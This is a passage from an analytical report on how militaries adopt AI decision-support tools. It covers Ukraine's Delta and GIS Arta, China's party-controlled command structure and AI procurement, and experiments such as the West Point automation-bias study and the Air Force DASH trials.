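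CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* reports that a ministry survey later found Kropyva and Delta among the three combat systems the military used most. This is good evidence of adoption, because soldiers had taken up both systems before being ordered to.

### From a sighting to a strike

A scout who sees a howitzer in a line of trees can mark it on a tablet using Kropyva, which sends the position to nearby guns and helps them coordinate their fire. GIS Arta also proposes who should fire. It takes reports from drones, observers and intelligence feeds, and an algorithm assigns each target to an available artillery unit based on the target's type, position and range. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* compares this to the way Uber assigns trips to drivers. According to Kim's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops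 with 'Uber App' Program*, which retells a report in The Times, the choice can include mortars, missiles and combat drones.

Delta shows the howitzer on a map with a classification, an image and details of the source. An officer who doubts the report can contact the person who made it. In a strictly centralised army, that question would have to go up one chain of command and down another, so Delta greatly changes how units share information.

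It is much less clear whether the tools changed who may approve a strike. Published accounts describe how target data reaches a gun crew but do not identify the post that approves the strike. When GIS Arta "assigns" a fire mission, an artillery commander may have to accept it first, or the crew may treat it as an order. In late 2024 Delta's developers were still building software to manage the sequence from reconnaissance to confirmed destruction, which suggests that approvals happened at least partly outside the system. A brigade could also strike faster by putting its drone operators and artillery officers in one room, without changing who has the right to decide.

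The same uncertainty affects the best-known claim about speed. According to Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an "Artillery Uber"*, a NATO assistant secretary-general said that Ukrainian software let crews of the German-made PzH 2000 howitzer prepare to fire in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch forces needed 20 minutes. The nickname "Artillery Uber" suggests that he meant GIS Arta. If both figures cover the same steps, the Ukrainians were 24 times as fast. But if the 20 minutes include approvals and safety checks that Ukrainian crews complete separately or skip, the software explains only part of the difference.

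### Which functions use AI

Kropyva and Delta became popular mainly because they share data. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) found that AI in the Ukrainian forces was still experimental and mostly used in supporting roles.

| Tool | What it does | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kropyva | Shows maps and calculates artillery fire | None described |
| GIS Arta | Assigns targets to guns | An optimising algorithm, which need not involve machine learning |
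| Delta Monitor | Shows reported enemy positions on a shared map | None needed for the map itself |
| Mission Control | Schedules drone flights so that they do not overlap or jam one another | None described |
| Delta Tube | Streams live video | None described |
| Vezha | Lets drone crews, artillery and command centres study video together | Unclear; people do at least part of the analysis |
| Avengers | Detects military equipment in video | Yes |

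In September 2024 the ministry said that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That is about 52,000 a month, or about 9% of the more than 600,000 enemy objects that military personnel were adding to Delta's map each month. The comparison is rough because both counts may include the same vehicle many times. Avengers can supposedly pick out camouflaged equipment and tell decoys from real targets, but the ministry gave no error rate.

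Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Delta as an example of AI decision support that has been adopted. That description fits Delta with Avengers better than it fits the original map. Ukraine's experience is therefore strong evidence that soldiers will share data through software from outside the army, but weaker evidence that they will follow a machine's recommendations.

### The ministry takes over

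The military disbanded the unit that had been developing Delta, and the team continued its work in an innovation centre that the defence ministry opened in 2021, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. On 4 February 2023 the government approved Delta for use in the country's defence and allowed it to run on servers abroad, according to Kyiv Independent's *Government introduces NATO-standard Delta management defense system*. Russian missiles could not easily reach those servers, but units needed an internet connection, often through Starlink satellites. Aerorozvidka transferred Delta to the ministry in 2023.

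CSIS dates Delta's official adoption across the defence sector to August 2024. The headquarters of the supreme commander-in-chief, Ukraine's president, decided to extend it to every unit, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units*. Yet a year later a new defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, signed another order to deploy it at all levels. His ministry said in *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* that Delta had passed a security check and proved itself in battles such as the defence of Kyiv in 2022. After this second order, Janes reported that it was still unclear when the forces would fully integrate Delta or whether it would become their main system.

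Ministry control brought bureaucracy. Hiring programmers became harder, and officials had to update regulations and address security concerns. CSIS still judges that Delta develops faster now than when volunteers ran it alone, but the figures it gives for development speed, more than 40 new features and 30 releases, are for 2022, before the ministry took control. The ministry has also adopted tools from the front. A territorial defence battalion wrote Vezha, which the ministry's engineers improved and connected to Delta in 2024. XVIII Airborne Corps also let its soldiers shape Maven, but Ukrainian soldiers sometimes wrote the software themselves.

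Many Ukrainian soldiers run these programs on their own phones. The ministry therefore offers a secure store with 68 applications and can erase the data on a lost phone, although joining was still voluntary when CSIS described it. Delta limits what each level of command can see. Units decide who may watch the video they stream, and this control may have made adoption easier.

### Counting hits

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
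|---|---|---|
| 600,000 a month | CSIS | Enemy objects that personnel report |
| 106,000 a month | CSIS | Drone missions planned in Mission Control |
| 2,000 a day | Shmyhal, reported by Janes | Targets destroyed using Delta |
| 130,000 | Shmyhal, reported by Kohanets | Targets that Delta users have verified as destroyed or damaged |
| $15 billion | Rustem Umerov, Shmyhal's predecessor, reported by Ukrinform | Russian equipment destroyed using Delta |

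CSIS also gives 100,000 users, but that was the developers' goal, not a count.

Kohanets writes in *AI-Powered Battle Network* that the 130,000 targets cover the time since Delta's launch. That is hard to reconcile with the daily figure of 2,000, at which Ukraine would reach 130,000 in 65 days. Shmyhal signed his order on 6 August and announced the total on 8 October, 63 days later, so he was probably counting from about the time of the order. The $15 billion figure in Ukrinform's *DELTA battlefield awareness system helps Ukraine obliterate Russian equipment worth $15B* is harder to assess, because Umerov did not explain how the ministry valued the equipment. None of these figures shows how many targets the same units would have hit without Delta.

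It is unclear whether rewards for recorded hits encouraged units to use the system. Rewards give units a reason to log more of their strikes, so recorded hits can rise even if the units destroy no more than before. National totals cannot be used to distinguish better fighting from better record-keeping. That would require counts for individual units from before and after they became eligible for rewards.

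### Two leaders and a committee

Communist Party officers share authority with regular officers throughout China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), even on submarines on patrol, according to Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns*. T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper, describes how this works in the ground forces. Every unit from the company upwards has a political officer, called a commissar in brigades and larger formations. The commander handles tactics and operations, while the commissar oversees loyalty, morale and discipline and reports on the commander's loyalty through a separate chain.

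Major decisions go to the unit's party committee, with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. The staff draft a plan, the committee reviews it, the commissar approves it for the party, and the commander gives final approval. In an emergency, the commissar or the commander may decide alone, but the committee reviews the decision afterwards.

T2COM calls the two leaders equals, but commissars tend to dominate because they control promotions and security files, according to an Association of the United States Army paper reposted by chinainarms. Both accounts are American, and T2COM wrote its paper partly to identify weaknesses that US forces could exploit. That paper also relies in part on Chinese rules and handbooks from 1995 and 2004, so brigades today may not follow the procedure exactly.

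T2COM reports that the PLA is considering AI as a way to speed up decisions. The need for party committee approval limits how much time this can save. Suppose the staff need six hours to draft a plan, and the committee and two leaders need another two to approve it. If software cuts the drafting to one hour, the total falls from eight hours to three, two of which are spent on approval. To make decisions much faster than that, the party would have to let the commander act alone more often.

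### The PLA's doubts about its officers

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) says that the PLA sees AI decision support as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the same researchers, says that China's leaders do not trust the military's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that China hopes to use AI and data to make up for its forces' lack of recent combat experience.

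These are outside readings of Chinese motives, and buying planning software does not by itself show that the PLA distrusts its officers. The PLA's own publications provide more direct evidence of distrust, though it concerns officers' honesty more than their judgment. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces, issued disciplinary rules that warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

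Lim (2026) cites the rules in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* and connects these doubts to Xi's purges. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Their removal left only Xi and one other member, Zhang Shengmin, who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can make up for the experience lost in the purges.

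The military's newspaper, PLA Daily, instead says that final authority over AI belongs to human commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles and found that the number explicitly saying this rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of the increase came from growth in the newspaper's coverage of AI, from 967 articles to 2,513. The share of those articles that made the claim rose only from about 5% to 6%. Still, the newspaper has never abandoned this position, and it publishes nothing without official permission.

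PLA writing usually argues that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and in making this argument it mentions commanders and the battlefield far more often than the party. Yet a PLA commander normally shares major decisions with a political commissar and a party committee. The phrase "the commander decides" therefore rules out a decision by a machine but doesn't specify which people decide.

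Lim also sees a practical problem with replacing experienced officers. Suppose a brigade reports that 90 of its 100 vehicles are ready, because its officers fear punishment, when only 60 work. Planning software that relies on the report will assign the brigade a task that needs 30 more vehicles than it has. False reports are less of a problem for software that finds ships in satellite images, since it does not use the brigade's reports. PLA Daily discusses poor training data and false reporting, but Lim found no article that connected AI's data problems to officers' fear of the purges. Officers may not see the connection, or they may be unable to publish it.

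### Central control or initiative below

Chinese military writers disagree about how command should change. According to *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026), some PLA researchers argue that future wars will overload senior commanders with data and that lower levels should make more decisions. The case against this is political, because Beijing strongly prefers to control the military through centralised command, and officers who decide more for themselves are harder for the party to supervise.

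AI could strengthen central control or give subordinates more initiative, just as live data in Next Generation Command and Control could help a US general interfere or help his subordinates act on their own. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* concludes that intelligentization clearly aims at highly centralised decisions. *China's Command Revolution*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that the PLA can keep central control and still allow more initiative, within limits. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) reports that other Chinese writers expect AI and human officers to make decisions together, each compensating for the other's weaknesses.

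Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues describe three possible futures for the PLA. It could delegate fully, keep centralised command, or be split between senior leaders who favour delegation and mid-level commanders who do not trust their subordinates. In the last case they expect more "skip-echelon command", in which senior officers bypass the units in between. They also warn that micromanagement could leave front-line units with autonomy in name only. They think uneven, incomplete delegation is the most likely outcome.

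A Chinese general who interferes with a platoon is doing what his leaders prefer, while an American general who does so goes against his army's stated doctrine. If the Chinese general delegates instead, he may have to explain to the party what his subordinates did.

### Purchase requests and a caged commander

Probasco and colleagues assembled more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. In others, it asked for software to link intelligence reports about the same target, predict social unrest, or help commanders plan a response to major events. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes rather than equipment for a whole force.

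The requests show what parts of the PLA wanted, but not whether they received or used it. They exclude classified purchases, which may be the most important ones. They are also no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual documents, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations. A related study by CSET covers 2,857 notices of contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. An award is stronger evidence than a request, but it does not show that a headquarters changed how it works.

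Chinese researchers have tested AI commanders in war games since at least 2017. That September, a program called Prophet 1.0, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams by seven games to one, and it won three to one in December, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*. An evenly matched program would win at least ten of twelve games only about 2% of the time, so Prophet was probably better than the human teams at that game. However, a game has fixed rules, and its software can supply far cleaner data than battlefield reports.

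Later systems were designed to represent more of a commander's work. The second generation of the wargaming program War Skull, launched in 2020, can adapt its strategy to different opponents, but its value in real combat is uncertain, according to Defense One (2025). The People's Armed Police Engineering University developed Aiwu LLM+, which adds large language models to a command system to help users plan tasks.

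The best-known experiment took place at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reports that a team led by Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer, built a virtual commander that imitates the experience, thinking, personality and flaws of human leaders. The team gave it supreme command in computer war games involving all branches of the PLA. According to NTD's *US Grapples With AI Policy as China Threat Looms*, the team built it so that large exercises could go ahead when senior officers were busy, and designed it to be forgetful.

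The researchers confined the virtual commander to the laboratory because only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. It replaces a person within the game but has no authority over real troops. It could still affect real decisions if officers trained against it and picked up its habits or mistakes.

| Kind of evidence on China | Main example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and official writing | PLA Daily on AI and commanders | The position that the leadership allows in print |
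| Procurement | Requests from 2023 and 2024 | What parts of the PLA wanted to buy |
| Experiment | Prophet 1.0 and the virtual commander | What researchers have tried in simulated wars |
| Observed use | No reliable public account of AI decision support in a working headquarters | Very little |

NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has spread through Chinese forces from the available information. Some headquarters may use it daily without outsiders knowing. Until there is evidence of that, China counts as buying and testing AI rather than adopting it.

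### Does war explain the difference?

Ukraine shows that a Soviet past does not prevent adoption from below. China is weaker evidence that the same past favours adoption from above, because regular use is unproven and the party's present control matters more than that control's Soviet origins. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that the demand for loyalty to the party permeates the PLA's culture. Ukrainian commanders do not answer to party committees, so the two forces now share less of the Soviet tradition than their histories suggest.

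The best evidence that war matters for adoption comes from within Ukraine. UnderDefense says it received a small but steady number of requests for Kropyva until Russia's full invasion in February 2022, and then had to set up something like a production line. The army's rules on who could approve a strike probably did not change overnight, so the invasion explains the jump in requests better than those rules do. Foreign donations also surged and made the demand easier to meet, but they too resulted from the invasion.

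However, war does not fully explain how quickly a force adopts these systems. China's short deadlines show that a force at peace can experiment quickly, perhaps because its leaders fear a future war with the United States. Ukraine was already at war when its military disbanded Delta's early unit, which shows that a useful tool can lose organisational support even during a war. That decision may have reflected rivalry, money or a quieter front.

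Authority helps explain who may introduce a new tool. A Ukrainian officer could accept a tablet from volunteers, and the ministry tolerated this because it had little to offer instead. A Chinese officer who put unapproved software from outsiders into his command post would have to justify it to a commissar who reports on his loyalty, so he might hesitate even in wartime. Because China also differs from Ukraine in not being at war, comparing the two countries cannot show how much of the difference is due to authority and how much to war.

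Ukraine's officers may also be losing some of the freedom the volunteers gave them. Shmyhal's order makes Delta the single platform for exchanging data and coordinating operations, according to Scroll.media. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' *Missile Forces and Artillery* still lists Kropyva among the artillery's tools. Delta and Kropyva share some data but are not fully integrated. A battery that prefers Kropyva can probably keep using it to calculate fire, but the ministry now has more control over how the battery's reports reach everyone else.

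## Experiments on how officers use machine advice

Experiments can measure how well officers judge a machine's advice, because the researchers know the right answers and can count how often people follow bad advice and reject good advice. Reports from a war seldom show this, because hardly anyone outside the headquarters knows which recommendations were wrong. Few of these experiments have used military participants. The most informative one tested cadets with pictures of aircraft. Trials by the US Air Force and the Army War College come closer to real staff work but measure much less.

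### Rejecting ten recommendations in a hundred

Suppose software labels 100 aircraft as friendly or enemy and gets 90 right. Automation bias would lead an officer to accept an "enemy" label even when she can see that the aircraft's tail has a friendly shape. Algorithm aversion would lead her to trust her own judgment over the software's, even if she is right only 70 times in 100. Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it otherwise.

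Now suppose she rejects ten labels at random, perhaps because her superiors expect to see some rejections. On average, nine of those labels are correct and one is wrong. Every aircraft in this example is either friendly or enemy, so each correct label she rejects becomes a mistake.

| What the officer does | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels rejected | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
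| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects ten at random | 9 | 1 | 82 |
| Rejects ten, of which seven are wrong | 3 | 7 | 94 |
| Rejects everything | 90 | 10 | 10 |

A headquarters cannot judge its oversight by counting rejected labels, because an officer who rejects at random can reject as many as one who rejects with skill. Oversight helps only if officers are more likely to reject wrong labels than correct ones. In this example, the officer improves on the software only if more than half of the labels she rejects are wrong.

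When software recommends strikes, hitting the wrong target may do much more harm than missing an opportunity. If 90 of 100 recommended strikes are good, an officer who rejects ten at random gives up, on average, nine good strikes to prevent one bad one. That is worthwhile only if a bad strike does more than nine times as much harm as a good strike does good. In that case the officer should reject all 100, because the ten bad strikes would do more harm than the ninety good ones would do good.

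More accurate software can make an officer's judgment worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer whose software is wrong one time in 100 gets little practice at spotting mistakes. She may also fail to act because the software raised no alarm, which is called an error of omission.

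### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were aged 25 or under, had attended university, and were drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course in international relations, and a little under half of those invited completed the test.

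Each participant classified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They first practised on five clear pictures, with feedback and no time limit. The test had ten pictures of partly obscured aircraft, and participants had seven or ten seconds for each. The five harder pictures hid one of the three features completely.

After answering, participants usually saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then keep or change their answer. In about one trial in nine, they received no advice and their first answer was final. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. They randomized the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct, so participants probably received about as much bad advice as good.

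| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, according to the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, according to the text and chart | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
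| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of the same trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for easier trials where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues give two sets of switching rates and do not explain why they differ. The higher rates appear to cover every trial in which the participant received advice. The lower rates are averages from the comparison of different kinds of advice, and Kahn and colleagues do not state which trials these averages include. Counting the trials without advice would not explain the gap, because it would lower the higher rates only to about 12% and 20%. In both sets, cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did.

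The adviser's testing influenced the cadets more than whether it was a machine. They switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description hardly affected the public. In both groups, switching rates after AI and human advice differed by about one percentage point or less, which was not statistically significant.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response is sensible if descriptions of testing are reliable, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a claim about the adviser, as an officer might respond to a supplier's claims about a product, and the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed that the claim did not predict the adviser's accuracy.

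The researchers measured errors only in the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice 20 times in 516 trials, and members of the public did so 143 times in 1,592. These rates understate the risk because they include the roughly half of trials in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The researchers' statistical model covers only the trials with wrong advice, so its estimates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public are more useful.

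The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, the 229 cases counted as aversion would be almost nine-tenths of the trials in which it was right. Cadets who got 77% right in practice are unlikely to have rejected so much good advice. Most of them had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but that comparison may mostly reflect how they counted. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

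### How far the cadets' results reach

The public's practice score of 52% is barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's, so some of what the researchers counted as automation bias may have been a reasonable choice. The cadets still do better after the researchers' model adjusts for the practice score, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference in skill.

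The researchers think military education and AI training may explain the result, though they say they cannot prove it. There is little support for the role of AI training in their own model, because participants with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice.

AI chatbots also became common in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's willingness to listen to an AI adviser could still have changed.

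The advice was also right only half the time, which is far worse than a force would accept from a real system. Cadets who are right 77% of the time do best to ignore such advice unless they see a reason in the picture to switch. Reluctance to change an answer therefore looks like good judgment in this test, but it would lead to mistakes with software that was right 90% of the time.

The cadets' task also differed from a commander's. Each cadet worked alone to identify aircraft in a test that took about 12 minutes, and mistakes put no lives at risk. A commander more often receives a plan that a staff has already discussed, and is responsible for the results. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the test with sergeants, officers from other services, and people in mid or late career. They also point out that an armed force can create the problem itself by instructing its people to trust a system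 more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie more in training, as with the Patriot crews of 2003, than in the individuals.

### Attitudes and Paul Lushenko's surveys

Paul Lushenko has studied trust in AI among people in the US military. In 2024 he and Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets' attitudes to future war. In 2025 he published a conjoint experiment, a method that varies the features of invented cases to find out which ones affect respondents' judgements. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views on how it should be used and overseen.

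The West Point cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, and also more likely to find it dangerous. Members of the public who thought AI was on balance more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

An officer's opinions about AI may influence whether they want a system in the headquarters, but they are a poor guide to how well the officer will use it. In the West Point model, participants' beliefs about AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, so officers who express caution in a survey may still miss the system's mistakes.

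### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for part of a battle manager's job, which is to direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Crews then work through simulated problems in Las Vegas. The first trial took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times faster in that trial without adding mistakes.

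| | DASH-2 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Choose the best available weapons for identified targets | Plan whole courses of action, such as an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base |
| Machines' speed | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Crews' speed | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Machines' options judged usable | "On par" with crews; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
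| Crews' options judged usable | No percentage given | 48% |

The speed-up in DASH-2 depends on what one counts. In total time, eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes. Breaking Defense compared the time per option and got a factor of 400. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said machines made recommendations 16 times faster. His figure may include work that the crews did themselves, but Collins does not explain it.

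Air Force officers also gave differing accounts of the quality of the DASH-2 options. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as the crews and that one change to an algorithm would have raised its accuracy from 70% to over 90%. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the machines' options were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A hurried officer could miss that a sensor cannot see through cloud, since the rest of the plan would look sound. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with the enthusiasm of the press release.

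In DASH-3, 97% of the best tool's options were judged usable, compared with 48% of the crews'. Henley reports these Air Force figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, but does not define a usable option or say how many options are behind either percentage. The figures compare the best of several tools with crews in general, so part of the gap may come from selecting the best tool.

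Ohlund himself gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but they had an hour for problems that included a strange electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship. One airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. They had read about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand, but many could not remember it under pressure.

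The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted every spreadsheet in that briefing and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. This is legitimate preparation, but in a war somebody would have to keep doing it as the figures changed every hour. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people announced closed airfields and delays by hand. DASH-3 was therefore a poor check on whether the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described.

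A commander can carry out only one plan, so the crews' 48% rate of usable plans is also less alarming. If a crew offers three options, as in DASH-2, and each independently has a 48% chance of being usable, the chance that at least one is usable is about 86%, though someone still has to recognise it. The machines' speed is the more convincing advantage, because an enemy launcher may drive away during the 19 minutes that a crew needs.

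Henley reports that the crews' trust in the tools grew during DASH-3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. More trust is welcome if the tool is reliable, but an officer who starts from an 80% solution has to find the part that is wrong. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how often crews found the errors. The Air Force could measure this by planting known errors among the options and counting how many bad and good options the crews reject.

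### More than 6,000 options in an hour

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours per problem and 50 hours for the whole set. Henley reports that 70% of solutions were valid in one case. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be unusable.

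No officer would read all 300 recommendations, and the tools ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. If a commander looks only at the top three, the quality of the advice depends on whether the ranking puts good options first. Many of the 300 may also be minor variations on one plan, such as the same bomber arriving by slightly different routes, and options for different problems may need the same aircraft.

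Ohlund gives a better reason for wanting so many options. A bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, jamming and other support. If software has already worked out the alternatives, a crew can switch quickly when one fails. That would be valuable as long as the software keeps checking the stored options against new information, since an option from an hour ago may depend on a tanker that has since left.

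Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns against relying on easily counted measures in AI planning, such as the number of options, and cites the American body counts in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Software companies competing in a trial have a similar reason to produce more options if the organisers reward quantity.

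### Linking the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force combined several AI tools in a two-week experiment called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that one tool identified what was happening, another matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and a third generated courses of action. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data from one to the next.

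Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager who took part, estimated that his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had previously needed for one. Ohlund said that early trends resembled those in the previous trials, but analysis of the data was still under way, and he did not say what share of the options were usable.

That share matters more when tools are chained, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time. An officer who sees only the final course of action may find a mistake harder to spot than one who checks each step.

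Another DASH round followed in July 2026. According to Henley's official U.S. Air Force account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. A member of the Space Force led the crew. Henley writes that the experiment showed such teams can significantly speed up the path to a strike.

### Wargames at the Army War College

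An Army War College game on 18 July 2025 showed how a machine's first suggestion can shape a discussion. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team of officers who planned a Pacific campaign with Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset. The officers asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it.

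Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The team built on it and noticed the problem half an hour into the game. Even then, one member said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose. The member's reply closely fits the definition of automation bias, because evidence against the plan was already available. But the rest of the team had noticed the flaw, which suggests that colleagues can catch a mistake that one person would accept.

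Cadets in the West Point experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the War College team asked the machine first and then thought within the limits of its plan, an effect known as anchoring. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore advise planners to think about a problem before they put it to an AI. The cadets' low error rates may be partly due to answering first, so they cannot be assumed to apply to tools like those in DASH, which give crews a draft to start from.

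In their other example, from 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not simply follow it. But both the students and the AI left out Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that models which learn from past patterns cannot reason about the unforeseen. One omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as the students made it too and the scenario did not mention Taiwan. The AI might have given a different answer if asked directly what the proposal had overlooked.

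Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so newer models may not share its weaknesses. The officer's deference is less likely to disappear with a better model and, based on Lyell and Coiera's findings, could become more common.

### Results that bear on adoption

None of these experiments shows adoption, because a two-week trial is too short to establish regular use. The error rates from West Point and the speeds and percentages from DASH measure performance. They would help explain adoption if the Air Force later fielded the best-performing tools or rejected them despite good results. Ohlund said after DASH-3 that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

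The War College team's eagerness is better evidence of why officers might adopt a tool. Nobody ordered them to use Donovan, and they turned to it at the first opportunity even though they had been warned against it. The cadets' response to stated testing is also relevant, because a service may be able to make officers more willing to follow a system by describing how thoroughly it was tested, though whether they should follow it depends on the tests.

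The DASH tools also leave decision authority unchanged. DefenseScoop quotes Ohlund as saying that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and prepares the options for a general. If officers resist systems that threaten their authority, battle managers have little reason to resist these tools. The commanders who control space and cyber forces may be less receptive, because a crew that finishes five or six tasks in an hour could send them five or six times as many requests.

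## Rules that reserve decisions on force for people

Armed forces usually use orders and doctrine to set who may approve an action. For weapons that can act without a person, the Pentagon also has a written policy, Directive 3000.09. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is the most often cited. The officials who drafted the directive had weapons in mind, but most of the systems that headquarters have adopted since 2020 only advise people.

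### Directive 3000.09

The current version of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced one from 2012, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined which levels are appropriate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

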